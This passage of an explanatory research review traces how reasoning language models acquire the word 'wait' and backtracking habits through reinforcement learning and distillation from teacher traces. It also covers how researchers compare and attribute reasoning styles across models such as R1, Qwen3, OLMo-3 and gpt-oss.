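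A panel of experts also judged 2 of 27 uses of the word from the end of pre-training to be reflective, and 15 of 27 (56%) from after mid-training. Kou and colleagues had decided beforehand to describe the later uses as reflective only if the share reached 75%, so they claim only that the word became more common.

Kou and colleagues report that the training data for the base models of Xiaomi's MiMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 included reasoning material, and that both models write "wait" about as often as OLMo-3's base model. But they tested no earlier checkpoint of either model, so these cases show that the word and the reasoning data occur together, but not when the models began using the word.

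Qwen's base models show a similar change across generations. "Wait" is nearly absent from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models, but all four Qwen3.5 base models write it, at rates between 0.97 and 2.21 per 1,000 tokens. One possible explanation is that reasoning traces entered the newer pre-training data, whether or not Qwen intended it. Further training then lowered the rate in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones. In the 9-billion-parameter model, for example, it rose from 0.97 to 1.43. These figures come from the preprint's text, which appears to count only finished responses. The preprint's tables, which seem to include responses cut off at the length limit, show the same directions of change but a much larger rise for the 9-billion-parameter model, from 0.93 to 2.94.

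### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited "wait"

Reinforcement learning made "wait" more common in both released RL-Zero runs whose base models already used the word. The rate rose by about a third in MiMo and about 2.5-fold in OLMo-3, where it peaked at 17.0 after 1,900 steps before falling back. The exact multiple means little because it depends heavily on how one samples from the model. At a lower temperature, which makes output less random, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model. Repetition probably inflated the final model's figure, since 29% of its responses in that test hit the length limit.

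OLMo-3's use of "wait" also changed. On one problem, the base model wrote it 10 times in a 2,162-token solution, and the final model wrote it 36 times in a 2,764-token solution. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", which at least questions the result, while the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

The punctuation of "wait" also changed during the run. At the start, 89% of occurrences took the form "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma, much as in QwQ-32B and the Qwen model distilled from R1. By the end, only 37.5% did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses that form in at most about 10% of cases, so the comma is a stylistic habit that a model could inherit from a teacher. But reinforcement learning can weaken such a habit, so a missing comma is poor evidence that a model never learned from another's traces.

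Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own recipe, and "wait" did not become much more common. After 400 steps without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its rate was 0.81 times the original, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the released run. With a small penalty, the rate ended slightly below or slightly above its starting level, depending on whether they counted unfinished responses. Starting from a base that already writes "wait" therefore does not guarantee that training will amplify it. They could not identify which part of the recipe makes the difference.

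In a more direct test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent, but after 400 steps the model did not write it once in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

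"Wait" vanished just as completely when the team raised the response limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. At the lower limit, almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the cap and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter responses, which could have explained the loss. The team also planted "Next," in the same position in another copy of the model, and reinforcement learning removed about 88% of those openers. Some of the loss of "wait" therefore reflects a general tendency to drop an artificial style, but "wait" disappeared more thoroughly than the neutral "Next,".

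The erased "wait" was probably unusually useless, since the example solutions were short and correct and the word must rarely have introduced a correction. In the experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, the example traces showed real backtracking, and reinforcement learning kept and strengthened that behaviour. A marker may survive only if the model has also learned to do something useful after writing it. A stricter test would put "wait" before genuine corrections and check whether it lasts.

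Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning sometimes changes the rate of "wait" considerably, although the preprint's summary says it barely does. The summary fits OLMo-3's main reasoning models, where the rate went from 3.86 to 4.52 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.52 to 4.23 in the 32-billion-parameter model. But the rate rose from 3.77 to 6.65 in MiMo and from 1.56 to 2.58 in Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models.

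### Whether the word signals an error

Kou and colleagues ran their planted-error test on OLMo-3 both before and after RL-Zero. These are the shares of solution openings after which the model soon wrote "wait":

| OLMo-3 7B | After an error | After correct steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 2.4 |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 2.9 |

They summarise these rates with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals. Let H be the rate after an error and F the rate after correct steps, and let z convert a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. Then

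d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

During RL-Zero, d′, which measures how well the word "wait" separates errors from correct steps, rose from 0.77 to 1.29. Meanwhile, c fell from 0.46 to 0.01, which means that the model wrote the word more readily whether or not there was an error.

The team had predicted the opposite, that "wait" would lose its connection with errors as it spread. Three of the predictions registered before the main experiments turned out to be wrong, including this one. The word's value as a signal changes during training, which makes it harder to use for estimating a model's uncertainty. In OLMo-3's main reasoning models, which were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, d′ rose slightly at one size and fell slightly at the other. The test covers only arithmetic slips in English mathematics problems, so the word may behave differently after a mistaken assumption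 or a bad choice of method.

Revisions themselves probably also became more common during RL-Zero. Expert labels on 60 sentences support this, although the share after training, 15.9%, could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. A small Qwen model used as an automatic judge found a decrease instead, but it wrongly labelled many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Its agreement with the experts on individual sentences was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge that found the right trend scored only slightly higher, at 0.71. Moderate agreement on individual sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will get the direction of a trend right.

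Unreliable labels also spoiled an experiment on the effect of "wait". Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step and let the model continue. By the Qwen judge's labels, the Qwen2.5-32B base was 36 percentage points more likely to revise the step after "Wait," than after "Next,", even though it never writes "wait" on its own. But in a check of 40 continuations, the judge flagged only about a quarter of the revisions that experts identified. A second measure, based on changed values, showed no effect and was even less reliable.

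If the effect is real, it fits the results from OLMo-2, where an added "Wait," prompted base models to look for errors. A model could learn from ordinary text what usually follows the word without learning to write it in its own solutions. Training on traces would then teach the model to write "wait", which it would already respond to by looking for errors. Human labels on a larger set of insertions, in base models that don't write the word, would test this.

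## What students learn from a teacher's traces

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces led 13 of the 14 models that Kou and colleagues examined to use "wait", but a student may learn to write the word without learning to check its reasoning. Several teams have tried to separate these two effects by varying the traces, the amount of data or the words that the student may use.

### The first copies

Attempts to copy o1's style began soon after its release. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, describes one by Open-o1, an open project that published a collection of responses with long chains of thought. Training Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B on the collection made their responses resemble o1's and raised their scores on reasoning tests.

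A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, as a teacher. o1-mini hides its trace and shows only a summary, so the team prompted it to expand the summary into a full line of thought. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) reports that a base model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of these samples beat o1-preview, the first version of o1, on the AIME competition. The team got this result about ten weeks after o1's release. The student did not necessarily outperform its teacher, because o1-mini also beats o1-preview on AIME, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out.

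Hiding a trace therefore doesn't fully prevent distillation. But o1-mini's expanded summaries may differ in wording from its hidden traces, so training on them is better suited to passing on a method than exact phrases.

R1's open traces removed the need for such reconstruction. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples and released the resulting models as R1-Distill. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 97.5% on MATH-500, compared with 61.0% for its base model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 94.0%, compared with 32.3% for its base model.

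The s1 project used only about 1,000 training examples. Its first model learned from the traces of a Gemini thinking model, and a later one, s1.1, learned from R1's. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports that s1.1 scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME and the R1-Distill model of the same size scored 50.0%. The difference is two problems out of 30, although R1-Distill had about 800 times as many training examples. The s1 team also inserted "wait" into the model's traces during generation to make it reason for longer, so a marker count on that output would include words the model did not generate.

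Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered training traces to find out which parts a student needs. Training on traces with wrong answers, or removing keywords associated with reasoning, had little effect on the student's scores. They concluded that the structure of the trace is critical, while the content of individual steps matters very little. Gandhi and colleagues had similarly found that Claude's failed Countdown solutions prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as its successful ones did. If a student doesn't need the keywords, it may learn from a teacher how to check and backtrack without picking up the teacher's vocabulary.

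### Distillation and zero-RL from one base model

A fair comparison of distillation with zero-RL has to start both from the same base model. For *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), Hu, Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B. They took all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 answer each one once, and fine-tuned the base model on the responses. About 15% of R1's answers were wrong, and the team kept those too. They then compared the student with three zero-RL models that other teams had trained from the same base:

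| | Base | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | None | 8,000 | 57,000 | 17,000 | 920 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 10.2% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| Tokens per response, AIME 2024 | 1,148 | 1,182 | 10,174 | 7,916 | 13,975 |

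The count of 920 problems understates the full cost of distillation. Each problem came with a solution from a much larger model, which DeepSeek had already paid to train with reinforcement learning.

The distilled student's vocabulary closely followed R1's. Hu and colleagues counted three groups of words in the responses to AIME 2024: conversational or "anthropomorphic" words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe"; connectors such as "but" and "alternatively"; and mathematical words such as "define" and "simplify". The student often used the conversational words, while DAPO, the main zero-RL model in the comparison, almost never used them or "alternatively". The two models used mathematical words about equally often. DAPO's overall pattern resembled the base model's. The student's responses were longer than DAPO's, but less than twice as long, so length can't explain these differences.

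The team then stopped the student from writing 16 of these expressions, including "wait", "hold on", "but" and "me". Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 34.6% to 26.4% on HMMT, another school competition, but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on the easier MATH-500. With the ban, the student still did about as well as DAPO on AIME 2024.

In one response, the student switched to Chinese partway through a number problem and wrote a phrase that means "but wait a moment, we may have missed some cases", replacing the banned English marker with a Chinese one. The fall in scores may therefore underestimate the importance of markers. It could instead overestimate their importance, because writing mathematics without "but" or "however" is awkward for any model.

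Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count two behaviours: "multi-perspective thinking or attempting", which means trying different angles on a problem, and "metacognitive awareness", which covers hesitation, verification and backtracking. Both appeared far more often in the distilled model's responses than in those of the base or zero-RL models. Zero-RL had not raised either much above the base model's level.

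The word counts are firmer evidence than the behaviour counts. The instructions for GPT-4o, the judge, gave "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here" as an example of metacognitive awareness, which may have biased it toward the model that uses such phrases. The team also counted behaviours per response, which favours longer responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO were both much more accurate than the base model and produced far more text, so they may do more checking than GPT-4o detected.

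### How little is enough

*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), the study's published version, also reports results for students trained on random subsets of the traces. A student trained on only 100 traces outscored all three zero-RL models on AIME 2025. Those traces cover few problems but contain a fair amount of text. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled about a million, and training went through them several times.

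The choice of teacher also mattered. The student reached 66.7% on AIME 2024 when trained on QwQ-32B's responses instead of R1's. It reached 12.5% when trained on responses from GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. That is below the base model's 16.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the two behaviours from GPT-4o's responses. But GPT-4o also solves fewer of these problems and writes much shorter solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those behaviours. The base model scored 16.8% when given only the question, but 5.8% with the prompt the team used for the students, so training on GPT-4o's responses may have helped a little.

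The team also tried to get suitable traces from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They showed it one response from R1 and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, described the two behaviours, and asked for solutions in the same manner. GPT-4o had difficulty writing good ones. Since so few examples are needed, Hu and colleagues suggest that people could write them by hand.

These experiments show that a student can acquire R1's style from a small set of traces, but not that any particular released model did. A developer could fine-tune on a few hundred traces from a competitor, traces written by its own staff, or selected samples from its own model. The results might look much alike, which limits what anyone can infer from a finished model. A small training set is also easy to leave out of a technical report.

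### Learning the word before learning its use

s1.1 seems to have learned to write "wait" from its small training set, but to have learned less well when to write it. Hwang and colleagues compared s1.1 with the R1-Distill model of the same size, which also learned from R1. They cut each trace off at successive points and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each one. In traces that reached the right answer, this probability tended to jump at one point instead of climbing steadily. A "wait" before the jump usually reopens the reasoning, while one after it usually re-checks an answer the model has already found.

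Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-Distill. But a "wait" in R1-Distill's traces was about four times as likely as one in s1.1's to come shortly before a very large rise in the probability of the correct answer. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, R1-Distill wrote "wait" more often than s1.1.

Hwang and colleagues' suppression of the words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively", also affected the two models differently. R1-Distill's average over three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. This seems to conflict with the large losses Hu and colleagues saw in their own student, trained on a similar number of traces. But Hu's group banned more words, including common ones, and the largest losses came on hard competition problems.

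The gap between s1.1 and R1-Distill could reflect their different starting models as well as the amount of data, which is the more obvious explanation. The s1 project started from a version of Qwen2.5 that had already had chat training, whereas R1-Distill started from the base model. Hwang and colleagues also describe their results as correlations. Training one base model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 traces from the same teacher would isolate the effect of quantity.

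A similar change happens during a single training run. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from Qwen3-32B, making eight passes over the set. They used fixed rules to detect backtracking, self-verification and changes of strategy in the models' answers to coding and science questions, which were not part of the training.

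Early in training, the student models' responses became very long and kept returning to unproductive approaches, and accuracy on several tests fell below that of the base model. As accuracy recovered, the correct responses contained more self-verification. Later, the models were more accurate, and their traces were shorter and wandered less. The students therefore imitated the teacher's long, wandering style before they learned to check their work more effectively. A researcher who examined only an early checkpoint might conclude that distillation teaches only style.

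Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over about 2,560 examples, and 48.0% after one pass over the full set. Traces that enter a model's pre-training data by accident may appear only once among trillions of other tokens, so we can't conclude from the success of small fine-tuning sets that a few stray traces on the web would have the same effect.

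Ren and colleagues also found that habits from a toy problem can carry over to serious ones. They trained the same base model on Countdown traces alone, and compared it with a copy trained on mathematics solutions from which they had removed the traces:

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% |
| Mathematics solutions without traces | 82.4% | 17.0% |
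| Countdown with traces | 91.5% | 41.7% |
| Mathematics with traces | 95.1% | 66.0% |

Countdown involves only simple arithmetic, so the improvement on competition problems probably came from the way of working shown in the traces. The base model had to be strong enough to use it. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started from much lower scores, gained less than one percentage point on either test from the Countdown traces. More generally, Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the traces without gaining much accuracy. Two students of the same teacher can therefore write similar traces but differ greatly in how well they check their work.

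### Fine-tuning that reduced backtracking

Training on traces doesn't always make a model backtrack more. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on physics problems and fine-tuned another on Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct traces for the same problems. They then searched 8,000 traces from each model for 13 patterns of explicit correction, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake":

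| Model | Backtracks per trace | In correct traces | In wrong traces | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 | 7,148 |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8,361 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 7,136 |

Fine-tuning made the traces longer but reduced the number of backtracks, so the number of backtracks per 1,000 tokens halved, from about 3.4 to 1.7. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the student copied its teacher's wordiness and lost some of its own tendency to correct itself.

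This rules out a simple version of the distillation account, in which every round of training on traces adds more "wait" and more backtracking, but copying is still possible. The student already backtracked a great deal after its training on R1's traces, and copying a second teacher that backtracked less would lower the rate. Woodward and colleagues also kept only correct traces, which may have contributed to the drop. The starting model's own correct traces contained fewer than half as many backtracks as its wrong ones, so a set of correct traces may underrepresent how often the teacher backtracks. The patterns would also miss corrections that the student had learned to phrase differently.

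Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged but shifted it towards correct traces. Woodward and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to correct itself more productively. Part of the shift may have occurred simply because the model solved harder problems after training. These problems need more corrections, and their traces now count as correct instead of wrong. Comparing only problems that the model could solve both before and after training would separate the two effects.

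The physics experiments also suggest that students learn best from a teacher whose style is close to their own. The starting model solved 39.4% of the easier validation problems. Training on traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised this to 58.4%, while traces from two larger and more capable models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, raised it only to 50.4% and 47.3%. Woodward and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss's traces were short and lacked the student's frequent reflection, while the larger Qwen model's traces were longer than the student's. If this holds generally, distillation would tend to reinforce a style that has already spread, because a model that reasons like R1 would learn most from other models that do.

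### A new ability or an old one

If a hundred traces can transform a model's scores, the base model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Li and colleagues found that students could learn long reasoning through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This also suggests that distillation draws on what the model learned in pre-training. Two studies examined the insides of models to test whether this is true of backtracking and other reasoning habits.

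Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with the R1-Distill model built from it. They fed both models the same traces, written by the distilled model, and used GPT-4o to mark where the traces backtracked. For each model, they averaged the internal activity about 8 to 13 tokens before those places and subtracted the average across the traces in general. The result is a direction, a pattern of activity associated with being about to backtrack, which they could add to either model while it wrote.

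Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack much more, but adding either model's direction to the base model did not make it start backtracking. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical. The base model's direction did not work by directly making the words "wait" or "but" more likely.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had an internal signal that the distilled model came to use as a trigger for backtracking. If so, fine-tuning only had to teach the model to respond to that signal. They call the result an existence proof because it covers one pair of models and one part of the mechanism. The signal was often active when no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Even random noise made the distilled model write "wait" more often. In these tests, they measured backtracking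 by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so they would have missed any reconsidering that the base model expressed in other words.

Venhoff and colleagues asked how much of a trained model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model. They used nine pairs of base and trained models, and for each pair they built a hybrid in three steps:

1. They sorted the sentences of the trained model's traces into between 5 and 15 categories, according to the model's internal activity.
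2. For each category, they found a direction that pushed the base model towards what the trained model would write next.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Whenever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they used its activity to pick a category and added the matching direction to the base model.

The measure of success was the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed:

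share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, Open-Reasoner-Zero 95.8% and their hybrid 81.8%, so the hybrid recovered 20.7 of 34.7 points, or about 60%. Three of the pairs shared this base model:

| Trained model | Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
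| R1-Distill-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Across all sizes, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four zero-RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the four distilled models, though the scores they list average closer to 8% over the three tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The larger distilled models recovered more than the smaller ones. They attribute this to larger base models already having more of the teacher's mechanisms.

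Control experiments on two of the zero-RL pairs support the method. Recovery fell below zero with the right categories but random directions, and it fell from about 77% to 20–28% with the learned directions but random categories.

The contrast between the two kinds of training is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models may reflect a weakness in how they found the directions. Style could be part of that weakness, because the method trains each direction to reproduce the trained model's exact next token, and a distilled model often writes words its base model rarely uses. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrids had to steer about 23% of tokens for R1-Distill but only about 12% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. A few directions may be enough to change how a base model reasons but not enough to make it write in R1's style.

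The zero-RL gap may also have been easier to close, because part of it may reflect ability that the Qwen2.5 base models already had but an unsuitable prompt hid. The hybrid also runs the trained model at every token, so it can detect exactly where the base model is about to diverge. The hybrid's results show that the base model can carry out useful steps with the right prompting, but not that the base model could have found the right moments for them alone.

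The two studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-Distill version are compatible, although the studies seem to disagree about distillation. Steering the base model recovered almost nothing in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments and produced no "wait" or "hmm" in Ward and colleagues'. The base model had a signal that came before backtracking in the traces it read, but the signal did not lead it to backtrack until it was trained on R1's traces. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition and may depend on the amount of training. Both studies used students trained on about 800,000 examples. Repeating the steering experiment on a student trained on 100 traces would show whether such brief training also changes the model's mechanisms or only activates them.

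## How alike the traces of different models are

Models trained on another model's traces often pick up its phrasing, so a close match between two developers' traces might be a sign of copying. Outsiders can check for a match only in the traces they can read.

| Models | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| R1, QwQ, Qwen3, gpt-oss | Full traces, from anyone's own copy of the model |
| OpenAI's o1 | A few samples that OpenAI chose; otherwise summaries |
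| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Gemini 2.5 at its release | Full traces |
| Gemini models since about May 2025 | Summaries |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full traces |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 models | Full traces, except for summaries of the longest, about 5% of cases |

Google showed full traces for about five months, starting in December 2024. Other developers could collect them during that time, as the s1 project did. Summaries of traces are much less useful for comparing style because their wording comes from the model that writes the summary.

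Most comparisons therefore cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models probably resemble each other more than reasoning models in general do, because many of them started from a Qwen base model, were trained on R1's traces, or both.

### R1's habit of reconsidering

To describe R1's typical trace, Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o label 400 R1 traces and then inspected the labels manually. The traces came from mathematics problems, questions with misleading background text, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests, with 100 from each. They divide R1's usual pattern into four stages: the problem definition, the "bloom" (the first pass, which ends in an interim answer), the "reconstructions" (later passes that reconsider it), and the final decision.

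The first and last stages took about the same amount of text in every task, while the reconstructions varied most. The bloom was usually the longest cycle. Later cycles tended to get shorter, although roughly every fifth one was longer, usually when R1 tried a new approach. In other cycles, R1 dropped a new idea partway through or went back over a point it had already settled, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

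They measured rumination by counting repeated five-word sequences and by calculating how varied the vocabulary was:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here p(w) is the share of the trace's words that are w, and N is the number of words. H is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats a single word. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated itself more and H was lower. Length explains some of this, because appending a copy of a text to itself lowers H without changing the vocabulary. But across the four tasks, the amount of rumination did not simply follow trace length.

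Rumination could be a better clue to a model's origins than checking in general. Any developer's reward might favour a first check that catches errors, but a fifth check of the same point rarely helps. R1 also often declares a point settled and then reopens it, so its statements of confidence seem to have little effect on what it does next. If another model has the same unhelpful habits, a shared source becomes more likely, although a reward that tolerates long responses could let such habits develop independently.

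### Qwen3 and gpt-oss on the same problem

Marjanović and colleagues later ran two newer models, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and gpt-oss-120b, on MATH-500. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0).

Qwen3 calculates the three values and adds them to get 14/3. It then writes "Wait, is that right? Let me check again" and repeats the addition. It recalculates each value and adds them a third time, then checks the signs and adds them a fourth time. In its trace, gpt-oss calculates the values, adds them once and gives the answer.

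Qwen3 also divided its text between the four stages in similar proportions to R1, and its cycles shortened in a similar way. Its traces were longer overall, with a relatively longer bloom. The likeness extends beyond the use of "wait" to the order and relative size of the stages and the habit of re-checking simple arithmetic. But Qwen's developers released this version about six months after R1, so the dates are consistent with either copying or separate development.

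There is less evidence on gpt-oss's style, because Marjanović and colleagues print only one of its traces, which reads more like a finished solution than like working. They measured trace length for all three models. On AIME problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell, and correct traces were shorter on average than wrong ones. The models could share this pattern without copying, because very short attempts may skip necessary steps and attempts that are going badly tend to run long.

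### R1 and gpt-oss on half a million problems

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They had gpt-oss-120b and R1-0528, the updated version of R1, solve the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and used only traces that reached the right answer. They then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label steps as proposing an alternative path, deducing the next result on the current path, verifying, or backtracking.

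| | R1-0528 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that propose | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 53% | 34% |

If each step depended only on the one before it, R1 would make an average of 2.1 proposals in a row and gpt-oss 1.5. Verification and backtracking together account for the remaining 4.7% of R1's steps and 2.9% of gpt-oss's. These figures are low partly because the judge may label a step a proposal when the model is backtracking by giving up on one method and suggesting another.

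Both models reason well and both sets of traces led to correct answers, so strong performance doesn't require R1's branching style. But both models propose alternatives and spend most of their steps on deduction, so reinforcement learning at two companies could have produced similar habits in different proportions.

Li and colleagues also looked at words that were hard for a student model to predict, many of which mark a turn in the reasoning. Their examples include "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" for R1-0528, and "Thus", "Check", "Actually" and "Wait" for gpt-oss. The absence of "Wait" from the R1-0528 examples fits Kou and colleagues' observation that a student of this teacher wrote "perhaps" and "but" far more than "wait". R1-0528 may still have used "Wait" often, because the list leaves out words that the student could predict easily. But the absence suggests that a model's most common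 markers can change between versions, so a comparison with "R1" may depend on which version the researchers used.

The two styles also had different effects on students. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on each set of traces and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests:

| Student | Trained on R1-0528's traces | Trained on gpt-oss's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
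| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The models trained on R1's text scored lower than those trained on gpt-oss's, even though they learned to predict their training text more accurately. Their training loss, which measures prediction error, fell to about 0.2–0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the models trained on gpt-oss's text. Longer training and a higher limit on response length did not remove the gap in scores.

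To explain why R1's traces were easier to predict, Li and colleagues point to their large share of routine text, such as simple calculations. Suppose 10% of the tokens in R1's traces have a loss of 1.5, 30% of those in another set have a loss of 1.8, and the rest in both have a loss of 0.1. The average loss is then 0.24 for R1's traces and 0.61 for the other set. These shares are invented, but they show how R1's traces could have a much lower average loss even if their turning points are almost as hard to predict. The students' exposure to similar traces in pre-training can't be the main reason for the difference, because Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out before R1 and showed it too.

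The students inherited the difference in style. After training on R1's traces, Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than after training on gpt-oss's. Some of R1's branching also seems to have hurt students' performance. Li and colleagues removed the 10% of R1's traces with the largest share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". With a long response limit, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 54.9% to 58.5%. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered it to 48.4%, so the improvement did not come simply from shorter examples.

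In the physics experiments by Woodward and colleagues, the student gained less from gpt-oss's traces than from a Qwen model's, which seems to support the opposite choice of teacher. But that student had already learned R1's style, while Li and colleagues started from base models. A direct style may be easier to learn from at the start and harder to adopt once a model has learned a different one.

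### Identifying the author of a trace

If reasoning styles had fully converged, nobody could tell which model wrote a trace. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces could be matched to their models, using 24,444 traces from 12 open models on problems in mathematics, science and code. They compared the models two at a time, so random guessing would be right half the time.

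Their method finds distinguishing features in the traces themselves instead of starting from a fixed list of behaviours. Llama-3.3-70B reads two models' traces for the same question, with the models' names replaced by code names, and describes how the traces differ. It then looks for those features in other traces, and a simple statistical model uses them to learn to predict which language model wrote each trace. When a prediction fails, Llama looks for more features. One version of the method records only whether each feature is present, and the other counts how often it occurs.

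The counting version was usually 80–100% accurate when the two models differed greatly in size, base model or specialism. Models from the same family were harder to separate. The clearest figures compare AceReason-Nemotron-14B with five other models. AceReason started as an R1-Distill Qwen model and then went through reinforcement learning:

| AceReason compared with | Base family | MATH-500, presence | MATH-500, counts | GPQA, presence | GPQA, counts |
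|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, its starting model | Qwen | 62% | 65% | 58% | 90% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen | 61% | 76% | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen | 58% | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| Magistral-Small | Mistral | 81% | 92% | 55% | 88% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Phi | 84% | 92% | 75% | 100% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen-based models are clearly harder to tell from AceReason than the other two models are. We would expect this from shared inheritance, but the comparison doesn't isolate the base model, because AceReason and R1-Distill also share R1 as a teacher and most of the developers did not fully disclose their training. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models would allow a better test, since they include Qwen and Llama students of the same teacher. If the two students' traces were hard to tell apart, that would point to the teacher's influence, whereas traces that still resembled those of each student's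 base family would suggest pre-training.

The pattern is weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Knowing which features were present did little to tell models apart, even some with different bases, but counting the features helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use similar strategies on hard questions and differ in how often they use each one. This fits independent emergence, since the same few strategies may work best on hard problems whoever trains the model. But the GPQA test covers only about 40 questions, so any single figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

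High accuracy in telling two models' traces apart doesn't rule out copying, because models with a shared origin can still differ recognizably. On GPQA, the counting method told AceReason from its own starting model 90% of the time. It also separated Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-32B with 80–93% accuracy, although Chen and colleagues describe the smaller model as distilled from the larger. The small model often restated the same point, while the large one checked whether its method suited the problem.

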